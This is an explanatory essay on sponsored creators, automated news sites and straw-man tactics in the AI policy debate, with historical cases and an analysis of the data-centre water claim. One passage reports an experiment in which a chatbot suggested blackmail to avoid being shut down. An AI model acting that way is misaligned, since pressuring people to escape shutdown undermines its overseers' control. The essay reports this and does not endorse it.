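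Frame's fellows had to devote 60% of the content they made during the eight weeks to AI's effects on society, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. They could cover subjects such as workplace automation as well as catastrophe, and the rule did not dictate their conclusions. One fellow, Janet Oganah, talks about AI mainly in relation to work, to an audience that is about 70% women. Frame's founders have since offered safety organisations something closer to a messaging service, proposing in a post to place fellows inside those organisations "to amplify your messages".

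ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of highly capable AI, pays established creators directly. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the popular science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The sponsorship evidently did not persuade Hank Green, the show's best-known presenter. He told the Inquirer that he wanted to expose viewers to a range of opinions and that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

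The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on AI risk, has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on more. According to the application page for its *Digital Media Accelerator*, every funded creator must disclose the institute's support. The institute's website also lists a $250,000 grant, *AI Narrative Project* (2026), to "engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media".

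Some of these groups describe their work in advertising terms. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* promoted a similar programme as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage" and claimed that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 minutes of viewing. At that rate, the $5,000 that SM4 offered for one TikTok video would buy about 600,000 minutes, equivalent to 600,000 complete views of a one-minute video. Mox gave the figure while recruiting, and minutes watched are a poor guide to what viewers remembered or believed.

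Creators may dramatise the subject without anyone telling them to. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told fellows at a Frame event about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to reach 10 million views. The new title had some basis in the research, but it emphasised the most frightening detail to attract clicks.

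Critics of the AI safety movement say that the movement is the real influence operation. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported Sacks's claim that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" was turning Americans against AI. The claim about funding is at least partly true. The Inquirer says that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on groups and grants concerned with catastrophic risk, mostly to persuade elite institutions. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and harm to relationships. If the donors had manufactured public hostility to AI, we would expect their own main concern to rank higher.

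Merve Hickok, who heads a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the field at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Even fully disclosed sponsorship can draw attention away from those effects, because creators who make sponsored videos about extinction have less time to cover problems such as biased hiring tools.

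### Disclosure, control and money

The table compares the campaigns on what the audience could learn, who shaped the message and who paid.

| Campaign | Could the audience see the sponsor? | Who shaped the message? | Where did the money come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build American AI, through SM4 | The two named creators marked their posts as advertisements but did not name the group | The group supplied talking points and sample lines | A non-profit that does not name its donors |
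| Urban Legend | Rarely; most posts had no label | Each campaign promoted a particular article | Mostly unknown; one post named Build American AI |
| The Wire by Acutus | No; the site called itself independent | Whoever gave the software its topics and background notes | Unknown; a contractor for Leading the Future used the site |
| Frame Fellowship | The programme is public, but viewers of a single video may not know about it | Fellows, subject to the 60% rule | Supporters include Mox and the funding platform Manifund |
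| ControlAI's paid videos | ControlAI talks openly about sponsoring them | At least one presenter kept his own opinion | ControlAI |
| Future of Life Institute's media programme | Its rules require creators to say so | Creators propose their own projects | The institute |

The safety groups do better on disclosure, but running a programme publicly does not ensure that its fellows' videos are labelled. Someone who comes across a Frame fellow on TikTok may not know that a safety programme paid for the creator's housing. The same problem can arise in print. Center for Humane Technology's *CHT's Emerging Voices in AI and Society Fellowship* offers $30,000, paid as fellows reach three milestones, and expects one to three opinion articles from each. Readers will know about the stipend only if the newspaper or the writer mentions it.

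Investigators have also looked harder at the industry side than at the safety side. Much of the evidence against Build American AI, Urban Legend and Acutus comes from the Midas Project, which has less reason to search for undisclosed payments by groups that share its concerns. The Inquirer examined the safety groups, but largely through interviews and a public event. Nobody appears to have traced the links in safety creators' posts the way Dowdell traced Urban Legend's, so the lack of a comparable scandal is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it looks.

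Giving a creator a script is more deceptive than giving them a subject, because the audience assumes the words are the creator's own, but it may not be more effective. Anand and colleagues found that the sponsored content they tested informed readers without changing their policy preferences. If AI videos work the same way, Frame's 60% rule gives its backers much of what money can buy, which is more attention to their subject, and leaves the fellows free to say what they think.

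The safety groups' money is easier to follow. On Manifund, a public fundraising site for projects, one Frame fellow listed their applications to other funders, including Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. But identifiable donors can still have a commercial interest in the outcome. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to AI safety work, were early investors in Anthropic, and the super PACs on the other side say the rules the safety movement wants would favour that company.

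## Amplifying the weakest claims of the other side

Most of the paid influencers and automated articles in the AI debate promoted their sponsors' own arguments. A company can also benefit when the public hears its opponents' weakest arguments. For example, someone who believes a chatbot uses a bottle of water for every email may stop listening to better complaints about data centres after learning that the figure is probably far too high.

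A company can amplify its opponents' weakest claims in four ways: it can plant a false claim for them to repeat, publicise the most extreme people on their side, lump their strong claims together with weak ones, or answer only the weak ones. Planting a claim always involves deceit, but the other three tactics can rely entirely on true statements, and people sometimes use them without meaning to mislead anyone.

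### Straw men and weak men

A straw man is a position that someone attributes to opponents who do not hold it. Suppose residents ask a council to limit how much water a data centre may take during droughts, and the developer replies that it would be foolish to ban data centres, although nobody has proposed a ban.

A weak-man argument is a poor argument that some opponents do make, presented as if it were their typical or best one. For example, if one resident says the data centre will empty the river within a year, the developer can disprove that claim and announce that it has answered the objections. This misleads the council even if the developer quotes the resident accurately.

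The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey add the hollow man in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), in which the speaker invents a silly position and attributes it to nobody in particular, often with "some say". They think each of these moves can be fair. For example, it can be sensible to deal with a bad argument first if many people believe it. The move becomes a fallacy when the speaker uses it to end the discussion early or to suggest that the other side is not worth hearing. By that standard, the developer may correct the resident about the river but must then discuss the drought limits.

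Aikin and Casey (2017) point out in *Straw man* that an audience can spot the misrepresentation only if it knows what the opponents really think. Weak-man arguments are especially hard to catch because a reader who looks up the quotation will find it is genuine.

### Team Themis and the false document

In late 2010 three security contractors, HBGary Federal, Palantir Technologies and Berico Technologies, drew up a plan for dealing with left-leaning critics of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. They called themselves Team Themis and took the plan to Hunton & Williams, a law firm that represented the Chamber. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Government contractors targeted Chamber of Commerce's critics*, the contractors thought the work could be worth $2 million.

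That December a Berico analyst emailed two of the firm's lawyers a report that suggested planting a "false document" in the hope that the Chamber's critics would release it. CJR's *The HBGary Federal Scandal* (2011) quotes the details. The document might contain financial information, and once it was public the contractors would "present explicit evidence proving that such transactions never occurred". They also proposed inventing a fake insider who would exchange messages with a coalition of trade unions. Both schemes were meant to prove that the group US Chamber Watch could not be trusted. If the critics had believed the document and published it without checking, people might then have doubted the accurate things they had said about the Chamber.

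Palantir and Berico confirmed that their employees' emails about the plan were authentic. Both companies said their top executives had not known about it, and they blamed HBGary Federal for the aggressive tactics. The Los Angeles Times found no evidence that anyone carried the plan out.

The Chamber said it had not paid the contractors and had not known about their proposals. ABA Journal's *Chamber Critics Cite Hacked E-Mails in Ethics Complaint Against 3 Hunton Partners* reports that the Chamber also said it had neither requested nor discussed such a plan. Some of the emails refer to contacts with the Chamber about gathering intelligence on its critics. These emails are a reason to treat the denial with caution, but they do not show that anyone at the Chamber heard about the false document.

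The proposal became public only because HBGary Federal's chief executive boasted that he had identified members of the hacker group Anonymous, which then broke into the company's email and released about 70,000 messages. A similar plan at a company that nobody hacked might well have stayed secret, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence of how often companies try this.

A document of doubtful authenticity can help the people it is supposed to embarrass. In 2012, Peter Gleick, a climate scientist, leaked internal papers from the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes climate science. Heartland said that one of them was a forgery and called the affair "fakegate". Gleick said the disputed paper had arrived anonymously in the post. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heartland Institute's digital billboards make bombastic comparisons* notes that the other papers, which Heartland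 did not dispute, supported the information in it. Nobody has shown that Heartland planted the disputed paper, but it allowed the institute to talk about forgery instead of its fundraising and its plans to spread doubt.

### The Unabomber billboard

Less than three months after the leak, Heartland put up a digital billboard beside a motorway near Chicago. It showed Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and injured 23, with the words "I still believe in Global Warming. Do you?" The campaign also used the murderer Charles Manson and the Cuban leader Fidel Castro. Heartland said in its press release that the most prominent advocates of global warming were not scientists but "murderers, tyrants, and madmen". It conceded in the same release that "not all global warming alarmists are murderers or tyrants" (Huffington Post, 2012), so it knew that its examples were not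 typical.

A murderer's beliefs about the climate have no bearing on whether it is warming. The climate scientist Ken Caldeira pointed out that Kaczynski also believed the world was round. But Heartland's spokesman said the billboard was for "people who aren't otherwise following the global-warming debate". Those people would be the least able to say who the leading advocates really were.

The billboard backfired. Heartland took it down after 24 hours, calling it an "experiment" meant to "turn the tables" on its opponents, but refused to apologise. The insurers State Farm and USAA withdrew their support, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists (2012). *Lumping global warming believers in with the Unabomber proves catastrophic*, in Maclean's, reports that Heartland supporter James Sensenbrenner, a Republican congressman, complained of "unsavoury tactics" and that experts asked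 Heartland to stop listing them.

The billboard carried Heartland's web address, so it was not an influence operation. This openness is part of why it failed so quickly. Everyone who disliked the comparison knew whom to blame, and Heartland had sponsors who could withdraw, which an anonymous account would not have had.

### "Sound science" and secondhand smoke

By the early 1990s, cigarette companies faced growing evidence that tobacco smoke harms nonsmokers. Philip Morris tried to make this evidence a small part of a much larger argument about bad science. According to UCSF (2001), which summarises a study of the industry's internal documents, the company worked through lawyers and public relations firms to organise other industries into a "sound science" movement while hiding its own role. It also paid for help in forming The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which was meant to look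 like a grassroots organisation of scientists and policymakers. The standards of evidence the movement promoted would have made it almost impossible to prove that secondhand smoke was dangerous.

The public relations firm APCO asked Philip Morris for $150,000 in fees and another $75,000 for the coalition's costs. DeSmog's *The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC)* quotes letters on the need for "a diverse group of contributors" and for linking tobacco with "other more 'politically correct' products". The blog Scepticwatch (2013) reproduces a list of Philip Morris's messages that applies the phrase "unfounded fear" to dioxin, Alar (a chemical that American apple growers used until a food scare in 1989), tobacco smoke and cellular telephones. Anyone who thought it silly to worry about telephones could easily dismiss the worry about smoke as well.

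At least two of the four claims on the list are strong. The most toxic form of dioxin causes cancer in people, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as a carcinogen in 1997. Grouping the four together discouraged people from looking at the evidence for each separately.

The coalition was a front group, and the evidence for Philip Morris's role comes largely from the company's own files. This is the only one of these historical cases in which a hidden sponsor is known to have carried out its plan.

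Campaigners can also lump their own claims together without help from their opponents. A writer for Fortune (2026) who follows Facebook groups opposed to data centres found that conspiracy theories had begun to obscure residents' real grievances. Some posts called data centres "killing machines" or tools for "population control". One alleged that Nvidia was secretly installing small data centres outside new homes so it could eventually "implant" people. A company that wanted to quote foolish statements could use posts like these instead of planting its own.

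### An answer to one mistake

In The Daily Wire's *A.I. Doomers Turn Murderous*, Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, gave a clear example of answering only a weak claim. Writing under his own name, he said that "the entire myth about water usage" came from an uncorrected error in a 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao.

In *Empire of AI*, Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population consumed. According to WIRED, Hao had misunderstood a unit and the figure was about 1,000 times too high. But Hao had publicly acknowledged the mistake months before Leamer's article and promised to work with the publisher on a correction. People had also been arguing about AI's water use for two years before the book came out. Even with the corrected figure, the facility's proposed water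 use would still have exceeded that of all the residents.

It was fair to correct Hao's number, but Leamer then treated the correction as if it settled the whole subject, a step that Aikin and Casey call a fallacy.

### Why hearing a bad argument might matter

The social psychologist William McGuire proposed in the early 1960s that people can build resistance to an argument by first meeting a weakened form of it, much as the body builds resistance to a virus. Pfau and colleagues later used this method, called inoculation, to protect people against front groups. In a 1961 experiment, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis chose beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Students rated their agreement on a 15-point scale. Those who read no attack on a belief averaged nearly 13, and those who read an attack without preparation averaged about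 7. Reading arguments in favour of the belief beforehand hardly helped. Students who had instead read objections and their refutations averaged about 10 after the attack.

In a companion experiment, Papageorgis and McGuire found that refuting some objections also protected students against others they had not yet seen. A company would want this effect, because people who have seen the claim about the bottle of water refuted might be harder to persuade with good evidence about a town's wells.

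*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (John Banas and Stephen Rains, 2010) combined 54 tests and found that inoculated people resisted a later attack better than people who had received no message, by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. If resistance follows a bell curve, the average inoculated person resisted more strongly than about two thirds of the comparison group did. The protection appeared to weaken after about two weeks.

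A weak argument may also do harm even if nobody refutes it. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman (2011) called this the weak-evidence effect in *When Good Evidence Goes Bad*, which reports five experiments. In one, people estimated the chances that public policies would achieve their aims, such as making a fifth of American cars hybrid or electric by 2025. Some of them first read about a measure that would help a little, such as a small tax credit. They gave lower estimates than people who hadn't, although others who judged the same evidence separately found it supportive. In another, weak evidence in favour of an election result made people less willing to bet on it. Fernbach and colleagues think that people focus on the weak cause in front of them and forget the others.

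There is also a reasonable inference that goes wrong when an opponent chooses the argument. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that strong evidence exists of a data centre straining a town's water supply. A campaigner who had such evidence would lead with it nine times out of ten. If the campaigner offers something weak instead, the reader should lower the estimate to about 9%:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

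But if the company chose which of the campaigner's arguments to quote, it would have quoted a weak one whether or not a strong one existed. The reader has therefore learned nothing about whether a strong one exists and should stay at 50%. A reader who doesn't notice that the company chose the quote will be far too confident that the campaigner has no strong argument.

The laboratory findings may not carry over to AI. McGuire's students were defending beliefs they already held and had never heard anyone challenge. Many people have no settled belief that data centres are harmless, so hearing a complaint refuted may not strengthen any belief. The weak-evidence experiments gave people one weak reason and little else to consider. Readers who also hear strong reasons may react differently, so the tactic probably works best when the stronger argument gets little coverage. A rebuttal can also introduce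 a weak claim to people who had never heard it, some of whom will believe it.

The size of the effect probably depends on the audience too. In *The Persuasiveness of the Straw Man Rhetorical Technique*, George Bizer and colleagues (2009) tested straw men using disputes about local proposals. The technique worked only when the proposal had little to do with participants' own lives. If that holds for AI, misrepresenting objections to a data centre should work better on a national audience than on people who live beside the site. Heartland evidently aimed at a similarly uninvolved audience.

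### How much water data centres use

The claim that AI wastes water is popular, some versions of it are badly wrong, and technology companies have answered it enthusiastically. Someone could reasonably suspect that the companies helped to spread it.

Data centres use a small share of the fresh water consumed in the United States. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a calculation by Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington and has become the best-known critic of the water claim. All American data centres used between 200 and 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, less than 0.2% of the roughly 132 billion gallons the country consumed each day. Most of that water supported the ordinary internet. Masley compares the AI share to the water footprint of 25,000 Americans at 422 gallons a day each, which is about 10.6 million gallons a day,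 or roughly a twentieth of what all data centres used. He expects AI to use up to ten times as much by 2030.

Local shares vary enormously, as figures from Masley and WIRED show.

| Place | Data centres covered | Water use |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | All data centres | Just under 0.2% of fresh water consumed |
| Newton County, Georgia | Meta's | About 2% of the county's water |
| The Dalles, Oregon | Google's | 29% of the city's water |
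| Near Santiago, Chile | One that Google proposed and later halted | More than 100% of what residents consumed |

A high share does not necessarily mean residents pay more. In *More Perfect Union videos are wildly deceptive on data center water use*, Masley reports that The Dalles needed to replace old pipes and a 75-year-old treatment plant. Household bills rose by 7.3%, and officials estimated that they would have risen by 23% without revenue from Google.

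Masley also says that the normal operation of data centres has not raised household water costs anywhere. But he accepts that Meta's expansion in Newton County contributed to the spending behind higher water rates there. Outsiders would also struggle to check a claim this broad, because companies often use confidentiality agreements to hide details of their projects. In 2022, the city of The Dalles went to court to avoid telling a newspaper how much water Google used.

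Independent experts mostly agree that data centres' national water use is not alarming, but that there is reason for concern in some places. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told WIRED that there was no nationwide crisis but that data centres would be "a big problem" in areas already short of water. In Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint*, Sarah Porter, who directs a water policy centre at Arizona State University, called the projected demand "not eyebrow-raising". Gleick, who co-founded a water research institute, said the important question was how much water a data centre takes from the region that supplies it.

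### Where the bottle of water came from

The bottle-of-water claim began as a serious academic estimate. In April 2023 Pengfei Li, Shaolei Ren and colleagues calculated in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, used a 500-millilitre bottle of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length answers, depending on where and when it ran. In September 2024 the *Washington Post*, working with Ren, estimated that the newer GPT-4 used much more, 519 millilitres for one 100-word email. The shortened version, one bottle per email, was easy to remember and repeat.

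Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water, or around a third of a millilitre. The *Post*'s figure is nearly 1,600 times higher.

Much of this gap could come from what each side counted. The academic estimates included water used in generating electricity, which a Bank of America report cited by Axios puts at about three quarters of a data centre's water footprint. They were also for older models, and the *Post*'s assumed a longer answer than some queries need. As WIRED noted, Altman did not define an average query or say whether his figure covered training. Readers cannot tell from the two numbers how much water a typical query uses, but they have good reason not to quote the bottle figure as a fact about current chatbots.

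### Who spread the water claim?

Industry could have covertly amplified the claim, the claim could have spread without a sponsor, or companies could have responded to it only after others had made it popular. More than one of these could be true.

Nobody has produced evidence of covert industry amplification. Such amplification would be documented if a court case or a leak revealed that an AI company or its agency had asked creators to push inflated water figures. It would be traced if investigators found that a company's money had reached a group that spread those figures, or that posts about water carried an industry contractor's tracking links. Investigators have looked for links of this kind in other cases, and Dowdell's work on Urban Legend shows what they look like.

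Some of the firms involved in AI politics have the experience to run such a campaign. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reports that Meta hired Targeted Victory, a consulting firm with close ties to Build American AI, for a national campaign to turn the public against TikTok. That history is a reason to investigate, but it is not evidence of a campaign about water.

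It is also doubtful that a company would benefit from spreading the claim. About 70% of Americans told Gallup in May 2026 that they would oppose a data centre in their community, and they gave equal weight to water and energy among their main concerns. Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, moved towards restricting the cooling methods that use the most water. An executive at one developer told Axios that "the court of public opinion has spoken loudly" against using water for cooling. If the industry had secretly promoted the claim, it would have made its own buildings harder to approve. Sponsors do miscalculate, as Heartland did, but the harm to the industry makes the theory less likely, even before anyone looks for evidence of funding.

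OpenAI said it had banned a network of accounts, probably run from China, that posed as Americans on X and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. There was no sign that an American company was behind the network. Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn't Create America's Data-Center Revolt* (2026) stresses that OpenAI found no evidence of meaningful reach beyond the network itself, and that the posts drew on real reporting about power prices. But a reader who saw only the title of Sharp's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026) might dismiss residents' complaints as Chinese propaganda. Publicity about a small foreign campaign can therefore discredit a large domestic one, even when the company that reported the foreign campaign described its reach accurately.

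The spontaneous explanation fits what is known about how the claim spread from an academic paper to a newspaper and then to ordinary conversation. Masley says he became interested because people at parties objected when he mentioned using ChatGPT. More Perfect Union, a video outlet with over two million subscribers, has since published many interviews with residents who fear for their water, and local activists have quoted its videos at government meetings. Masley thinks some of its titles are designed to attract clicks. He gives no evidence that an AI company pays for the videos, and it would be odd if one did, since the outlet uses them to campaign against the companies' projects.

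Critics of AI may also prefer the water argument because it is simple. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* suggests that objecting on copyright grounds leads to a dispute about fair use, whereas people who say AI wastes clean water feel they have "pre-won the argument". This is speculation about motives, but it is consistent with Porter's view that concern about water is largely a "substitute" for wider worries about the industry.

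Companies have openly rebutted the claim about data centres' water use, after it was already well known. In November 2025 the leaders of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, wrote in a Fox News article that data centres used less water than America's golf courses. By June 2026 Google, Amazon and Microsoft had each begun new efforts to explain and justify their water use. These were signed statements about a real public concern, so they were not influence operations.

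The golf comparison still rebuts only the easiest version of the complaint, which is about national water use. The country's roughly 16,000 golf courses make data centres' total use look modest, but a town that is short of water needs to know about its own supply. The Google data centre that used the most water in 2024, in Iowa, used about 2.7 million gallons a day, more than even a heavily watered golf course. The former senator Kyrsten Sinema, who co-wrote the article, was at the time promoting a data centre in Arizona that residents opposed partly because of its water use.

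The coalition also shared one of Masley's posts about AI and energy prices. Masley says no company pays him, and no public evidence contradicts this. An industry group can promote an independent writer whose conclusions suit it without making the writer any less sincere, much as tobacco companies publicised research they had not funded.

Spontaneous spread and open rebuttal explain everything publicly known about the water claim. Companies may still have made the claim worse by keeping their figures secret. When a city goes to court to hide a data centre's water use, people will rely on whatever estimates they can find, including bad ones.

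Defenders of the water claim can mislead people too. Aikin and Casey use the term "iron man" for replacing someone's poor argument with a better one. Suppose a campaigner says that every email uses a bottle of water, Masley disputes the figure, and a defender replies that he is ignoring drought-stricken towns. The harm to those towns is a better argument, but Masley was responding to the claim about emails. The defender's reply covers up the campaigner's mistake by making an accurate correction look like an evasion.

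### Acutus and the radical critics of AI

The closest known case in AI to such a covert campaign concerns people instead of water. The Wire by Acutus, the automated news site that a contractor for Leading the Future used, ran articles blaming journalists and grassroots organisers for recent violence against OpenAI. Another article was about John Sherman, a former broadcast journalist who campaigns on AI safety and had suggested on a podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI.

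Johnston describes how the site went well beyond reporting the remark. Acutus named the clients of Sherman's video production firm, which has nothing to do with the podcast, and said it had asked each of them whether they knew about the comments and would keep working with Sherman. It also named a former lieutenant governor who advises Sherman's non-profit, and reported that she "did not denounce the calls for violence".

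If Johnston's summary is fair, Sherman was predicting what people would do, and Acutus turned a weak-man argument into a straw man by describing the remark as a call for violence. Questioning the clients also put pressure on Sherman's income, which has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous.

An independent newspaper could still reasonably have asked whether campaigners' language had encouraged violent attacks. On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "no data centers". Days later a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and then tried to force his way into OpenAI's headquarters, according to The Soufan Center (2026). However, the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that two incidents do not establish a unified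 movement, and that hostility to technology is not a single ideology.

In the Daily Wire article, Leamer made much the same argument as Acutus, calling the shooting at Gibson's house "a predictable outcome of escalated alarmism". He signed the article and the website named his organisation, so his readers could allow for his interest, which Acutus's readers could not do.

The resemblance between the two does not prove that Leading the Future or Build American AI ordered the Acutus articles. The super PAC admitted that a vendor had used the site, but that does not show who chose Sherman as a subject, what instructions that person had, or whether the AI articles were part of the vendor's work. A brief naming Sherman or an invoice for the article would settle much of this. Acutus had too few readers to make Sherman the face of AI safety on its own, even if someone meant it to.

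The accounts that Lorenz and Johnston connected to Build American AI raise the more serious possibility that an industry contractor posed as an AI critic. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* describes a network of anonymous accounts, tied to people connected with the super PAC, that posted offensive content and personal attacks. A "false-flag" call for violence is made by someone posing as a member of the other side. If a contractor wrote such posts while pretending to be an AI critic, they would resemble Team Themis's false document much more than Heartland's billboard, because the extreme opponent would be invented.

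The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the super PAC, and its headline makes a stronger claim than its description does. A tie to people connected with an organisation does not prove that the organisation paid for the posts or knew what was in them. To prove that, investigators would need to show who controlled the accounts when the violent posts appeared, and who was paying that person to write them.

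## When companies promote a risk instead of denying it

Cigarette makers denied for decades that their product killed people, but in May 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public statement warning that AI might cause human extinction. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Columbia Journalism Review named Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. The statement committed signatories to no specific action, and it was only 22 words long because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat was or how to stop it.

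A company could have several motives for promoting a risk argument about its own product, and each should leave different traces.

| Possible motive | How the company would gain | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Burdening rivals | New rules cost competitors more than they cost the company | Support for rules that fall hardest on rivals, and opposition to exemptions for small firms |
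| Diverting attention | Officials worry about a distant danger instead of a present harm that is expensive to fix | Warnings when rules on present harms are close, and less concern about those harms afterwards |
| Advertising | A dangerous product sounds like a powerful one | Warnings timed to launches, about abilities that customers want |
| Sincere belief | Perhaps not at all | Warnings that began before there was a product to sell, and support for limits that would cost the company money |

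One person can have more than one of these motives. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. That may have been an honest forecast, but it also gave employers an idea of how much they might save by buying Anthropic's product.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In a 1983 article called *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere and selfish supporters can end up behind the same law. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because it closed their legal competitors one day a week. The two groups did not have to meet, and a politician could please both while quoting only the Baptists.

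The selfish supporters of a rule often care most about its details. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal power stations had to fit scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while mining interests in the eastern United States, where the coal is high in sulphur, wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner western coal. A simple limit on emissions would have served the environmentalists at least as well, but not the mining interests.

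Suppose an AI safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but half for a start-up with $40 million. The large company gains an advantage even though it pays too. Exempting firms below a certain size would remove most of that advantage, so a company's attitude to exemptions is better evidence of its motives than its general enthusiasm for regulation.

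If the bootleggers succeed, the result is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Yandle's model applies whether or not the Baptists are right about drink. Yandle also treats the two groups as different people, but the head of an AI laboratory may worry about loss of control and still own shares that would rise if Congress passed rules that burdened start-ups.

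### The charge that extinction talk is a strategy

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that AI companies have improved on the tobacco playbook. In Kayser-Bril's account, cigarette companies asked for more evidence of a present harm, while AI executives talk about a future one. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. Talk of extinction made those problems look small and implied that only the companies that built such powerful systems could control them. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the language of the extinction statement and praising voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

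Others made a similar complaint as soon as the subject became front-page news. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds while companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power. Bender has also argued that such warnings are a kind of hype because they assume the technology is as capable as its sellers say. An essay in Flux discusses why the people who profit from AI lead the calls to fear it, and suggests that pointing to a hypothetical threat demands much less of them than dealing with immediate harms. By October 2026, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) were arguing in *Expert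 Comment* that if companies say their technology threatens humanity, the public that pays for it should demand more from them than promises of economic growth.

Kayser-Bril cites no internal documents, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story's power and used it than that they agreed on the strategy at a secret meeting. The case is therefore an inference from timing and the companies' interests, and some of the timing is doubtful.

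*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House report from October 2016, described a scenario in which superintelligent machines escape human control and humanity dies out. The report raised this scenario to say that it should have little effect on current policy. Kayser-Bril, however, says that government documents from before 2023, including American ones from 2016, did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. Officials did take the idea much more seriously later, as Kayser-Bril says, but companies did not introduce them to it in 2023.

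In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on a personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. At the time, Altman had no OpenAI product to advertise or regulator to distract. The belief could still have been useful later, when OpenAI needed to recruit researchers and attract donors.

The pause letter is better evidence against Elon Musk than against the industry. Musk signed it and announced a new AI company, xAI, that July, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Kayser-Bril also says Musk had used the same trick before, when he promoted the "hyperloop", a theoretical system of passenger capsules, to stop California from building a high-speed railway. If that was his aim, he failed, because California went on building the railway.

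The AI Act's history doesn't fit the theory very well. The version the European Union adopted in 2024 kept its rules on AI in hiring, policing and other sensitive areas, and added duties for the makers of the most powerful general models. The Commission's main proposal to delay and loosen the Act came in November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech, and it gave competitiveness as the reason.

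### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

If extinction talk works as a distraction, people who hear it should worry less about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks.

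The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or job loss. People remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw. A substantial fall in concern about immediate harms would have been hard to miss in a sample that large.

Sympathy for the extinction argument is unlikely to explain this result. Hoes announced the findings by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom", according to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum. The commentary is sympathetic to people who fear catastrophe, but it accepts that some arguments are attempts to change the subject. It concludes that we should usually expect one worry about AI to add to another instead of replacing it.

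The experiment does not rule out distraction in legislatures or newspapers. People can worry about two things at once, but a legislature that spends an afternoon on extinction has less time for hiring software, and newspapers have limited space. The participants saw a few headlines, not three years of coverage, and nobody asked them to choose which problem the government should tackle first. Hoes was careful to say, in the University of Zurich's announcement, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

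### What companies told the Senate

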